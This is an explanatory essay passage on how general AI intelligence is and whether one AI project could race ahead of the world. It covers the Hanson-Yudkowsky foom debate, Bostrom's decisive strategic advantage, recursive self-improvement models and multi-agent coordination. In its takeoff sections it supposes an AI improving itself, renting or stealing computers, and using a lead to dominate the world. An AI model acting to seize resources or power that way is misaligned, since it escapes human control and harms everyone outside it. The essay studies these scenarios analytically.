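ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. Still, the best verified score in March was about 0.5%, so within six months models went from almost complete failure to near perfection at learning unfamiliar games. Progress this fast makes AI's current limits an unreliable guide to what it will be unable to do next year.

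### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to rank AI systems on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence". Strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one field, and makes errors that few people would make. A system could have human-level intelligence overall without resembling a human at any stage of its development.

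They again object that the weights in a single scale are arbitrary. Suppose a model scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in vision, while a person scores 40 and 90. The person has the higher average, 65 to 55, if the two subjects count equally, but the model leads 72.5 to 52.5 if mathematics counts three times as much as vision.

The objection is compatible with the large common factor in benchmark scores because that factor describes differences among AI models, which have similar designs, training and weak spots. Models can be easy to rank against one another but hard to rank against people. For the same reason, a language model's high score on an IQ test doesn't mean what it would mean for a person. In people, the score is correlated with many other abilities, and nobody has shown that it is correlated with the same abilities in machines.

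Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a system can make silly mistakes and still have general intelligence, or be brilliant at one kind of task without having it. Sceptics and enthusiasts both often rely on such examples.

The argument about weights would not apply to a system that was better than people at every task they care about. It would score higher under any weights, and the strangeness of its remaining failures would matter little to the people competing with it.

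### An archipelago of experts

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) argue that a collection of skills, however large, isn't intelligence. They think intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use one inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. They think language models are more like "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most people would fail this test too. In a 1980 experiment, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is similar: aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 participants found it without a hint.

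Human experts don't seem to be much more flexible than AI models. Kilov cites studies in which neologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Wally in a crowded picture. Skilled bridge players had more trouble than beginners adjusting to arbitrary rule changes. He concludes that experts mostly draw on a stock of specialised responses so large that it looks like general understanding. If we call that intelligence in people, he argues, then to be consistent we must also accept an artificial "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principle, as a general intelligence.

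Kilov argues persuasively that expertise is narrow, and his evidence fits well with the racetrack and street-seller examples. But most of it comes from people who had already learned something, so it is weaker evidence of how people learn. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology could retrain in a few years, whereas an archipelago of separate skills can't handle a new task until someone builds an island for it. In the tumour experiments, most people found the answer once they were told that the story was relevant, so they could apply the idea but hadn't noticed that it fitted.

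A model with enough separate skills could do a wide range of tasks even if it were poor at learning. That could be enough for an employer who wants ordinary work done, but Chollet would consider it skill without much intelligence.

### Does training in one field help in others?

The case against the archipelago view is that AI has become broader largely through general training rather than by adding specialist systems. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it presented in 2020, only to predict the next piece of text. Brown and colleagues compared eight versions, the largest with over a thousand times as many weights as the smallest, and found that average performance across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size. Some skills appeared rather abruptly. Kilov cites three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1% in a version with about 6 billion weights to 80% in one with 175 billion.

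Making models larger didn't help with everything. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that even GPT-4.5, a far larger model, scored only about 10% on the first version of ARC, where people scored over 95%. Scores rose sharply only after developers built models that work through a new problem step by step before answering.

Larger models usually see more text about every subject, so their broad improvement doesn't show whether learning one subject helps with others. A better test is to change the training in one field and measure performance in the others. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared otherwise similar models trained with and without computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, and programming twelvefold. Training on code therefore helped with other subjects,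 but much less than it helped with programming.

Whether skills transfer to other fields also depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open-weight models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone. It often lost some of its other abilities when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but when it learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, the gains carried over well to other fields. Developers have since relied heavily on the second method, which may be one reason recent models are good at so many things.

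Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it was never explicitly trained, and that it beat most purpose-built systems on RoboDojo. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% there, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. If this improvement came from skill at text and programming, it would be strong evidence for the deep world. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and the training data could still have included other robot tasks or simulations of them. Outsiders can't check, because they don't know what the training data contained.

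## Could one project become far more intelligent than the rest of the world?

When Yudkowsky answered Chollet in 2017, he left out his own case for a local takeoff. He had already debated it at length with the economist Robin Hanson, starting in late 2008 on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew everyone else, an event he called "foom". Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but across the whole economy at once. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange along with a transcript of their live debate in 2011.

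### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team did this for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders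 and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because a mouse helps a programmer work but doesn't improve her brain. An AI that improves its own program, he argued, also improves the system that will make the next improvement.

Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and suggested additions, so they mainly disagreed about how strong each factor would be for AI.

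### Yudkowsky on returns to intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his case as a question about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses the intelligence it has to become more intelligent.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led to k new neutrons on average. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and took two minutes to double its output, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round.

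Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain takes vastly more computing power than the last, so reinvestment soon brings almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI raises the growth rate of the world economy, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** An AI improves its own software, or rents or steals more computers, and gets far ahead before it needs to wait for a new chip factory.

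His main evidence for the explosion was human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. If improvements to intelligence had become steeply harder to find, it would have. Suppose the difficulty stays the same but each improved mind finds the next improvement itself. A strong enough mind would then improve faster and faster, though a weak one would get stuck. Humans have never been in this position, because farming, science and computers did not let them redesign their own brains.

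Evolution is fairly weak evidence for a forecast about software. We have only one lineage to study, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the pressure to become more intelligent was probably rising in it. That could have hidden any increase in the difficulty of becoming more intelligent. He also accepts that the steps that were hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for engineers. And if much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture, as research on the collective brain suggests, then better brains explain only part of it.

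High returns alone don't imply that one project would pull ahead. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, partly because China could cheaply import knowledge that already existed. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans in this way, because useful human genes never reached them. Yudkowsky described two extreme scenarios, which differ in several respects:

| | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
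|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| New methods | Kept secret | Published or sold |
| Source of an AI's progress | Mostly its own work on itself | Mostly the wider economy |
| Late stages | A sudden jump in ability | Gradual gains, with others close behind |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected the returns to outweigh the other factors. A project with a seven-day lead might use that time to gain the ability to shut down its rivals. He granted that shared code had sped up progress in chess programs, which made him take the global scenario more seriously.

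### Hanson on modules

In a short 2014 version of his case, Hanson argued that "intelligence" just means average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks the human brain is good at these tasks because evolution filled it with useful modules, and that most tasks need many modules at once. He noted that this would produce a g factor even if the modules varied independently, as in Thomson's dice model.

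Software also consists of modules, and people improve them piece by piece, often by adapting an old one to a slightly different setting. A system that innovates well across a broad range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules. To out-innovate the world, a project would need much better versions of nearly all of them, which Hanson thought was too much work even for a project as large as the one that built the first atomic bombs. He didn't think a clever overall design would be enough either, because in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought most software progress had become possible only when hardware got cheaper.

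He concluded that "there's no one place to improve it". Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but someone in the year 1000 who heard that it was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith building an industry by himself and using it to rule the town. Eric Drexler's later idea of AI as a collection of separate services has a similar starting point.

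Hanson's conclusion depends on people having to build the modules one at a time. Even if a mind has thousands of specialised modules, as he argues, a single learning method might be able to produce many of them from data. Improving that method would then improve all the modules it produces, and so improve intelligence in general.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Hanson was responding to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that the answer depends largely on how quickly AI improves. Bostrom imagined a project whose AI passes a "crossover", after which the AI itself makes most of its improvements. The rise from human level to far beyond might then be fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate rise was more likely than a slow one.

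He compared these durations with the usual gap between competitors. Countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets often succeeded years apart. If the second AI project is a year behind and the rise takes two weeks, the first project completes its rise long before the second begins its own.

The first project could then gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. But the holder might not use it. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom thought that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back than a government.

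Hanson replied that Bostrom had assumed the most important part of his argument. In Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, the combined ability of humanity is a flat line, as if nobody outside the project were improving anything. But better software also helps outsiders write better software, and they start with nearly all the world's resources. A secretive project stops others from copying its work but gives up the money it could earn by selling that work. Hanson asked what would let one small project innovate faster than a world that was already trying its best.

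Bostrom is right that if one project's rise takes much less time than the lag between it and the next project, the first will have no rival at its level for a while. Hanson disputes that this condition would be met.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that a project has 0.1% of the world's research ability. Everyone else together has 999 times as much. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the project needs about ten more doublings than everyone else to match them. If it doubles every a months and the others double every b months, this takes

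10 / (1/a − 1/b) months

| Project doubles every | Everyone else doubles every | Time until the project matches them |
|---|---|---|
| month | 12 months | about 11 months |
| month | 2 months | about 20 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | about 10 years |
| month | month | never |

In the second row, ideas leak out and speed up the rest of the world. The project still wins eventually, but its rivals and their governments have nine more months to react. In the last row, everyone's ability grows explosively and the project's share stays at 0.1%.

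A project's starting share matters less than how much faster it grows than everyone else, which depends heavily on how much leaks. Still, a project that starts with 10% of the world's research ability needs only about three extra doublings, which shortens the wait in the first row from 11 months to three and a half. A project could match the world's research ability without ruling the world, since it may have no army or factories.

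A large lead is easier to gain, but probably harder to keep, if one general method underlies most abilities. A project that finds a better method can then improve at everything at once, so it could grow much faster than its rivals. But a general method may also be easy to copy. An employee who changes jobs can take a simple idea with her, and a competitor who knows only that something works has a good hint about where to look. If intelligence is instead a mass of details, no project can improve all of it quickly, but one that has collected the details is hard to imitate, as ASML is with its thousands of suppliers.

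### What deep learning has shown

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took off about four years after the debate began and has tested several of its predictions.

Hanson judged poorly how to make a machine broadly capable. He thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of facts about the world by hand, while Yudkowsky considered it nearly worthless. Systems that learn from data have since become far more capable than Cyc. A language model learns law, chemistry and programming from similar training, without a separate team building a module for each. This is hard to reconcile with the view that there is no single place to improve intelligence, although Yudkowsky did not clearly predict that such simple training would produce such broad skills.

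Hanson predicted more accurately than Yudkowsky what progress would require. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that, with the right program, a desktop computer of that year could run a mind about as clever as a human, but progress has needed more and more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power behind leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year, while algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. By those figures, slightly more than half of the progress came from hardware. A lone genius with little hardware is therefore unlikely to win. But the expense of chips also excludes nearly everyone else, and Hanson listed unequal resources first among the things that widen a lead.

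Hanson was also right about sharing. He expected AI designs to converge, as cars and steam engines had, while Yudkowsky expected them to remain so different that improvements would stay with the project that made them. Most leading models now use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. Yudkowsky was partly right about learned knowledge, because merging two language models that different developers trained from scratch is still very difficult. Leading developers also now keep many of their best methods secret, which is one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff.

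So far, no developer has stayed ahead for long. According to an analysis published in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for roughly a year from March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

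These figures count against the view that a small lead in AI already helps the leader pull further ahead. However, they track models rather than companies, so a company that replaces its own best model also adds a change of leader. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and a developer may be using a better one privately. The lead can also change often within a small group. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. It also finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

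A short delay could also become a large gap if progress sped up. If ability doubles every year, a rival seven months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, the same rival has less than 1%, because seven months is seven doublings. Humans did most of the research during the close races since 2024, so those races are weak evidence about a period when AI does it.

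### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI systems already do much of the programming at the companies that make them. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. The share was under 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code, and code output per person has since risen eightfold.

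Writing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times. Suppose a researcher spends half her time programming, and AI makes that half eight times faster. Her work then takes 56% as long as before, so she gets through it about 1.8 times as fast, assuming the extra code is as useful as the old. The figures on code output also come from Anthropic, which sells the tool they describe.

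A more direct approach is to ask how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or training compute from outside the loop. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently.

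In their basic model, researchers and AI systems together make algorithms more efficient, so that developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find further improvements. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

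The direct effect covers whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. For example, suppose it is 0.4, that 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability raises research output by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Even with AI's help, each doubling of efficiency then takes longer than the last. If the first took 12 months, the second would take nearly 14 and the third nearly 16.

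If AI becomes twice as helpful to research, the last elasticity rises to 1.6 and the total to 1.2. The doubling time then shrinks from 12 months to about 10.4, then 9.1, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point, but capability could grow a great deal before then.

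Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's capabilities index to estimate where we are now. They find that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that can write and test software on their own. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was worth about eight points, which would double research productivity at 9% a point and triple it at 15%.

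By this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough, but the figure has been rising, and it rests on companies' own reports and a simplified model. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists behind the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* how much depends on automating the whole job. In their simple simulation, with software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, modelled growth becomes infinite within six years.

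An acceleration could also end once the parts of the work that AI can't speed up become the bottleneck, much as Chollet argued about science. Cunningham and colleagues expect short-lived "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will probably help most where a computer can quickly check the result. Other possible bottlenecks include data, researchers with good judgment and compute for experiments.

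Their model also separates narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so an AI could become superb at making AI programs more efficient while remaining mediocre at law or nursing. Good's argument began with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but the loop may not require that much breadth and may not produce it. Breadth matters more for what the winner could do afterwards, because a project needs many kinds of ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

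### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and computers eventually run into physical limits on energy and materials. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

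Computer chips are a well-known example of ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The same figures can still support an intelligence explosion. Multiplying the researchers by 18 is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times over those four decades, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. If chips could do the research, and twice as much computing power meant twice as much research, the feedback loop would be more than strong enough for an explosion. Chips can't yet do the research, and people also had to build factories and machines along the way, so the true return on thinking alone must be lower.

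The objection about steady gains depends on how much difference each gain makes in practice. A chess program that gains the same number of rating points each year eventually goes from losing to amateurs to beating the world champion. Similarly, if every point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by a fixed percentage, steady growth in the index would make productivity grow exponentially.

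Thorstad is more convincing about the burden of proof. The fossil record and Good's one-paragraph argument fall far short of showing that an explosion will happen. Bottlenecks are also a serious possibility, and nobody has measured most of them. His objections are good reason not to assume an explosion, but we can't dismiss one given the measurements from 2026.

### Three types of explosion and who would hold power

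An intelligence explosion could extend beyond a single company. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops: AI could improve AI software, improve chip technology, or build more chips with the help of robots. They expect AI to take over software research first because all of the work is on computers, and chip production last because it includes mining, construction and other physical labour. The first type of explosion involves only the software loop, the second adds chip technology, and the third adds chip production.

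| Type | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the US and perhaps a single company |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to produce the new chips | about 75% | The same owners, plus firms in the chip supply chain in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
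| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build new factories | about 90% | Many countries and industries, probably including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are the paper's rough judgments. They apply only if AI has already automated the work, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. Still, the pattern is plausible. A loop that includes more of the economy is harder to stop, but it is slower and has more owners.

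Davidson and colleagues think Bostrom's fastest scenario, a rise within minutes, hours or days, is very unlikely, because training a leading model takes about three months and compute is limited. A software explosion would probably take at least months. That is close to the current gaps between rivals, so Bostrom's comparison no longer gives a clear answer. A leader seven months ahead might finish before the next company started, but a leader only a few weeks ahead might not.

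The three types could also happen in sequence. In one of the paper's scenarios, a software explosion multiplies effective computing power about a thousandfold and then fades, followed later by slower growth through chips and factories. The company that won the first stage would enter the second with by far the best AI, and could use it to negotiate with chipmakers or find ways to do without them. The supply chain's share could also be split unevenly. If the loop needed newer chips, ASML and the governments that can block its sales would have far more influence than the thousands of replaceable firms.

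## Would many cooperating AI systems spread power or concentrate it?

The debate about takeoff is mostly about one project whose AI keeps improving. Advanced AI might instead consist of many systems that each do part of the work and pass results to one another. That would not necessarily spread power, because one company could own all of them.

### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI by the services it provides, such as translating a document or planning a car's route, and objects to picturing it as a single mind with its own goals. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of services covers nearly everything people want done, including developing new services.

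Drexler imagines all possible tasks laid out in a space where similar tasks are close together. Services cover this space like tiles, and broader services cover larger areas. The system sends each request to the nearest service. If no existing service covers the task, another service trains a new system for that type of task, which takes more time and resources the first time. Online shops already match customers with products in a similar way, and Drexler mentions that Alibaba does so for billions of items and customers.

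The collection as a whole would be general because it could keep filling its gaps, but no single part would have to be general. A translation service might contain a lot of knowledge about chemistry and history but only translate, and it wouldn't need to include the machinery that trained it. This resembles Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skill programs it produces.

Drexler argues that nobody needs to put all this into one self-improving agent. People value AI for the jobs it does, and no job requires every ability. A single agent would also have to do internally everything the separate services do, so it would hide the complexity without reducing it. Separate parts are easier to test, and developers can compare rival designs or use one system to look for another's mistakes. He still thinks people will probably build such agents, because many want to, but he expects equally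 capable services to exist first.

He argues that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and he doesn't predict whether power will spread or concentrate. Research was spread across many independent groups when he was writing, and it could stay that way. But if private research tools improved very quickly, a leading group could pull far ahead.

Drexler also describes an advantage of centralised learning that requires no such acceleration. A single developer can pool the experience of every copy of its system. If a company has 100,000 self-driving cars that each cover 30 miles a day, it collects three million miles of experience daily, which would take a rival with 1,000 cars 100 days.

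### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) build on Drexler's model. They worry that safety research has concentrated on single powerful systems. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability first appears in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. An AI agent here is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, to complete a task in many steps.

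In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The agents differ in their tools and in the software around them, which developers often tune for one field in ways that make it less effective in others.

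The economic case for this division of labour is that the best models are too expensive for most jobs. A business that sorts customer emails has little reason to pay for a model that can prove theorems, so it buys a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support countless specialised agents, along with "routers" that send each task to a suitable one. Agents could also buy skills from one another or hire people for narrow jobs, especially physical ones.

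Agents need to communicate to cooperate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to reach outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers find one another and hand over tasks. Connecting 20 agents to 30 tools could take 600 separate pieces of software, one for each pair. A shared standard reduces this to 50 connections, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much for general ability as better agents do, and that this ability could increase suddenly, for example if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks.

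It might be hard to tell when a network had become generally intelligent, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They would track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into stable, closely connected clusters.

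Each of these measurements is difficult to make. If the agents have many owners, perhaps nobody can see the whole network. Whether an agent can solve a problem "alone" depends on which tools it has during the test, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. The agent that searches for filings might manage the entire financial report if it could also run code.

### Would one general model replace the specialists?

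A network of specialists is only one possible route to very advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI might progress from human-level ability to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it roughly defines as AI more capable than large organisations of people. The four pathways are large groups of agents, bigger models, new methods and recursive improvement. They could all happen at once, but progress in single models could make the specialists unnecessary.

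This has already happened to some extent. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. The transformer may not be best for all three, but it has become the usual choice, and general language models translate well. Tomašev and colleagues supported their hypothesis by noting that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people 16 hours or more. An agent built to make up for a general model's weakness is no longer needed once the next model lacks that weakness.

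Falling prices also weaken the case for specialists. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the cost of the computing needed for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Suppose a task costs $1 with a general model and 10 cents with a specialist. After two years at that rate, it would cost about 6 cents and 0.6 cents. The specialist is still ten times cheaper, but it now saves less than 6 cents per task, which may not justify the effort of finding, connecting and checking another supplier. A company that runs the task a billion times a year would still save over $50 million, so specialists are most likely to remain in use for routine work done on a huge scale.

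Tomašev and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper. Drexler's framework can also accommodate a general model, as a single service that covers many tasks. His claim that general ability doesn't require a single agent with its own goals would still hold. But if the same model provides what were ten narrow services, one company may replace ten suppliers.

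### Coders, writers and coordinators

Even if everyone used the same general model, they could use it in many small firms or in one enormous one. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model what would determine which happens. They take the definition of universal intelligence that Legg, a computer scientist, developed with Hutter and apply it to firms.

In the paper's main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Every product needs both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills, which is pulled toward the lower score. A coder alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, as does a writer alone. A coder and a writer working together average 5 in each skill, so their competence is 5.

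Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". It could let people compete with an AI that is better than any one of them. For example, an AI that scores 3 at both coding and writing easily beats a lone coder or writer, but it loses to the pair. Adding another copy of the AI doesn't help, because the average of two identical scores is the same score.

The workers' ability to coordinate determines how large a firm should be. Output per worker is

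competence × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

- m is the number of workers.
- c is their average coordination score.
- The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises steeply in small firms and then levels off.
- The last term is the net cost of coordination. When c is below 1, it reduces output per worker more and more as the firm grows.

Output per worker is highest when the firm has

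1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

workers. Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, which gives a best size of six. Six coders in one firm produce 5.0 units each, compared with 3.6 if each works alone and 4.8 if twelve of them share a firm. Three coders and three writers together produce 13.8 each.

Competence does not appear in the formula for the best size. If all the workers become twice as competent, the firm produces twice as much but has no reason to grow. Better coordination does make larger firms worthwhile, and the effect is strongest near 1:

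| Coordination | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 17 |
| 0.97 | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The example also has two coordinators, who score only 1 at coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. They would come last on any individual test. Yet adding one coordinator to a team of six raises the firm's output from about 83 to 91, and that coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 0.70 working alone.

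Once coordination (c) exceeds 1, each extra worker makes the others more productive, however large the firm already is. Human organisations don't work like this, because attention is limited, information gets lost in handovers and people have their own careers to consider, but AI copies might. In a very large market, the cost of producing Q units would then grow in proportion to Q^(1/c). If c is 1.1, ten equal firms would spend about 23% more than a single firm to produce the same total.

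Imas and colleagues prove that as the market grows without limit, one AI firm's share approaches 100% if the AI's coordination is above 1, while every firm's share shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. A small improvement in coordination, say from 0.99 to 1.01, could therefore turn an industry of many firms into a monopoly.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues apply the model to four kinds of AI, each available in any number of copies at a fixed cost per copy. They compare a "deep" market, which can absorb any amount of output, with a "niche" market, where demand runs out. The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators.

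| AI | Task skills | Coordination | Deep market | What happens to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | About the human average | About the human average | Small AI firms of about seven copies, alongside human firms | All keep their jobs, but coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than every human | Not above 1 | Small firms in which coordinators work with AI | Coders and writers move to the niche market, where they earn less than coordinators |
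| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best humans at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm | Coders and writers keep jobs in the niche market, but some coordinators lose theirs |
| ASI | Better than every human | Above 1 | One giant AI firm | Coders and writers keep jobs in the niche market, but coordinators lose theirs |

In this model, AI that coordinates well concentrates production and can take over an industry, even if its skills are modest. Superhuman skill alone doesn't have this effect and can leave an industry full of small firms. The argument that compounding intelligence leads to concentration therefore fails in this model.

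People could lose their jobs well before a giant firm appeared. In a variant of the example where people have better alternatives to working in these firms, AI coordination rises gradually from 0.80. When it reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero.

Imas and colleagues present these results as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to prevent anything so extreme. Some of their other assumptions matter just as much for questions about power. Any firm can rent the AI at the same price, so nobody gains an advantage by owning it. A rival could also enter with the same technology, so even the giant firm that supplies the whole market only breaks even. A real firm of that size might keep its methods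 secret, buy up the chips or own the model that its rivals need.

The scenarios with many small firms also depend on the assumption that everyone can rent the AI. All of the AI systems in them are copies of one model. If a single company owned that model and could set its price, thousands of otherwise independent firms would depend on that company.

### Do groups of agents beat single ones?

Most of the experiments that Imas and colleagues review suggest that AI is still far from coordinating well enough for a giant firm. They cite Toby Ord's 2026 estimate that a group's output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. In the example's formula, coordination scores in this range give a best size of two to four agents, though the 1.75 in that formula is only illustrative. Imas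 and colleagues add that the estimate leaves out a major benefit of groups, their ability to finish sooner.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues found that groups of language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, depending on the system. Agents misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or didn't check the result properly. These failure rates don't show that a single agent would have done better.

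*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with groups of agents. Groups did 39–70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, and groups without coordination amplified errors up to 17 times. But on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a group with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. As with human teams, the benefit seems to depend on whether the work can be divided.

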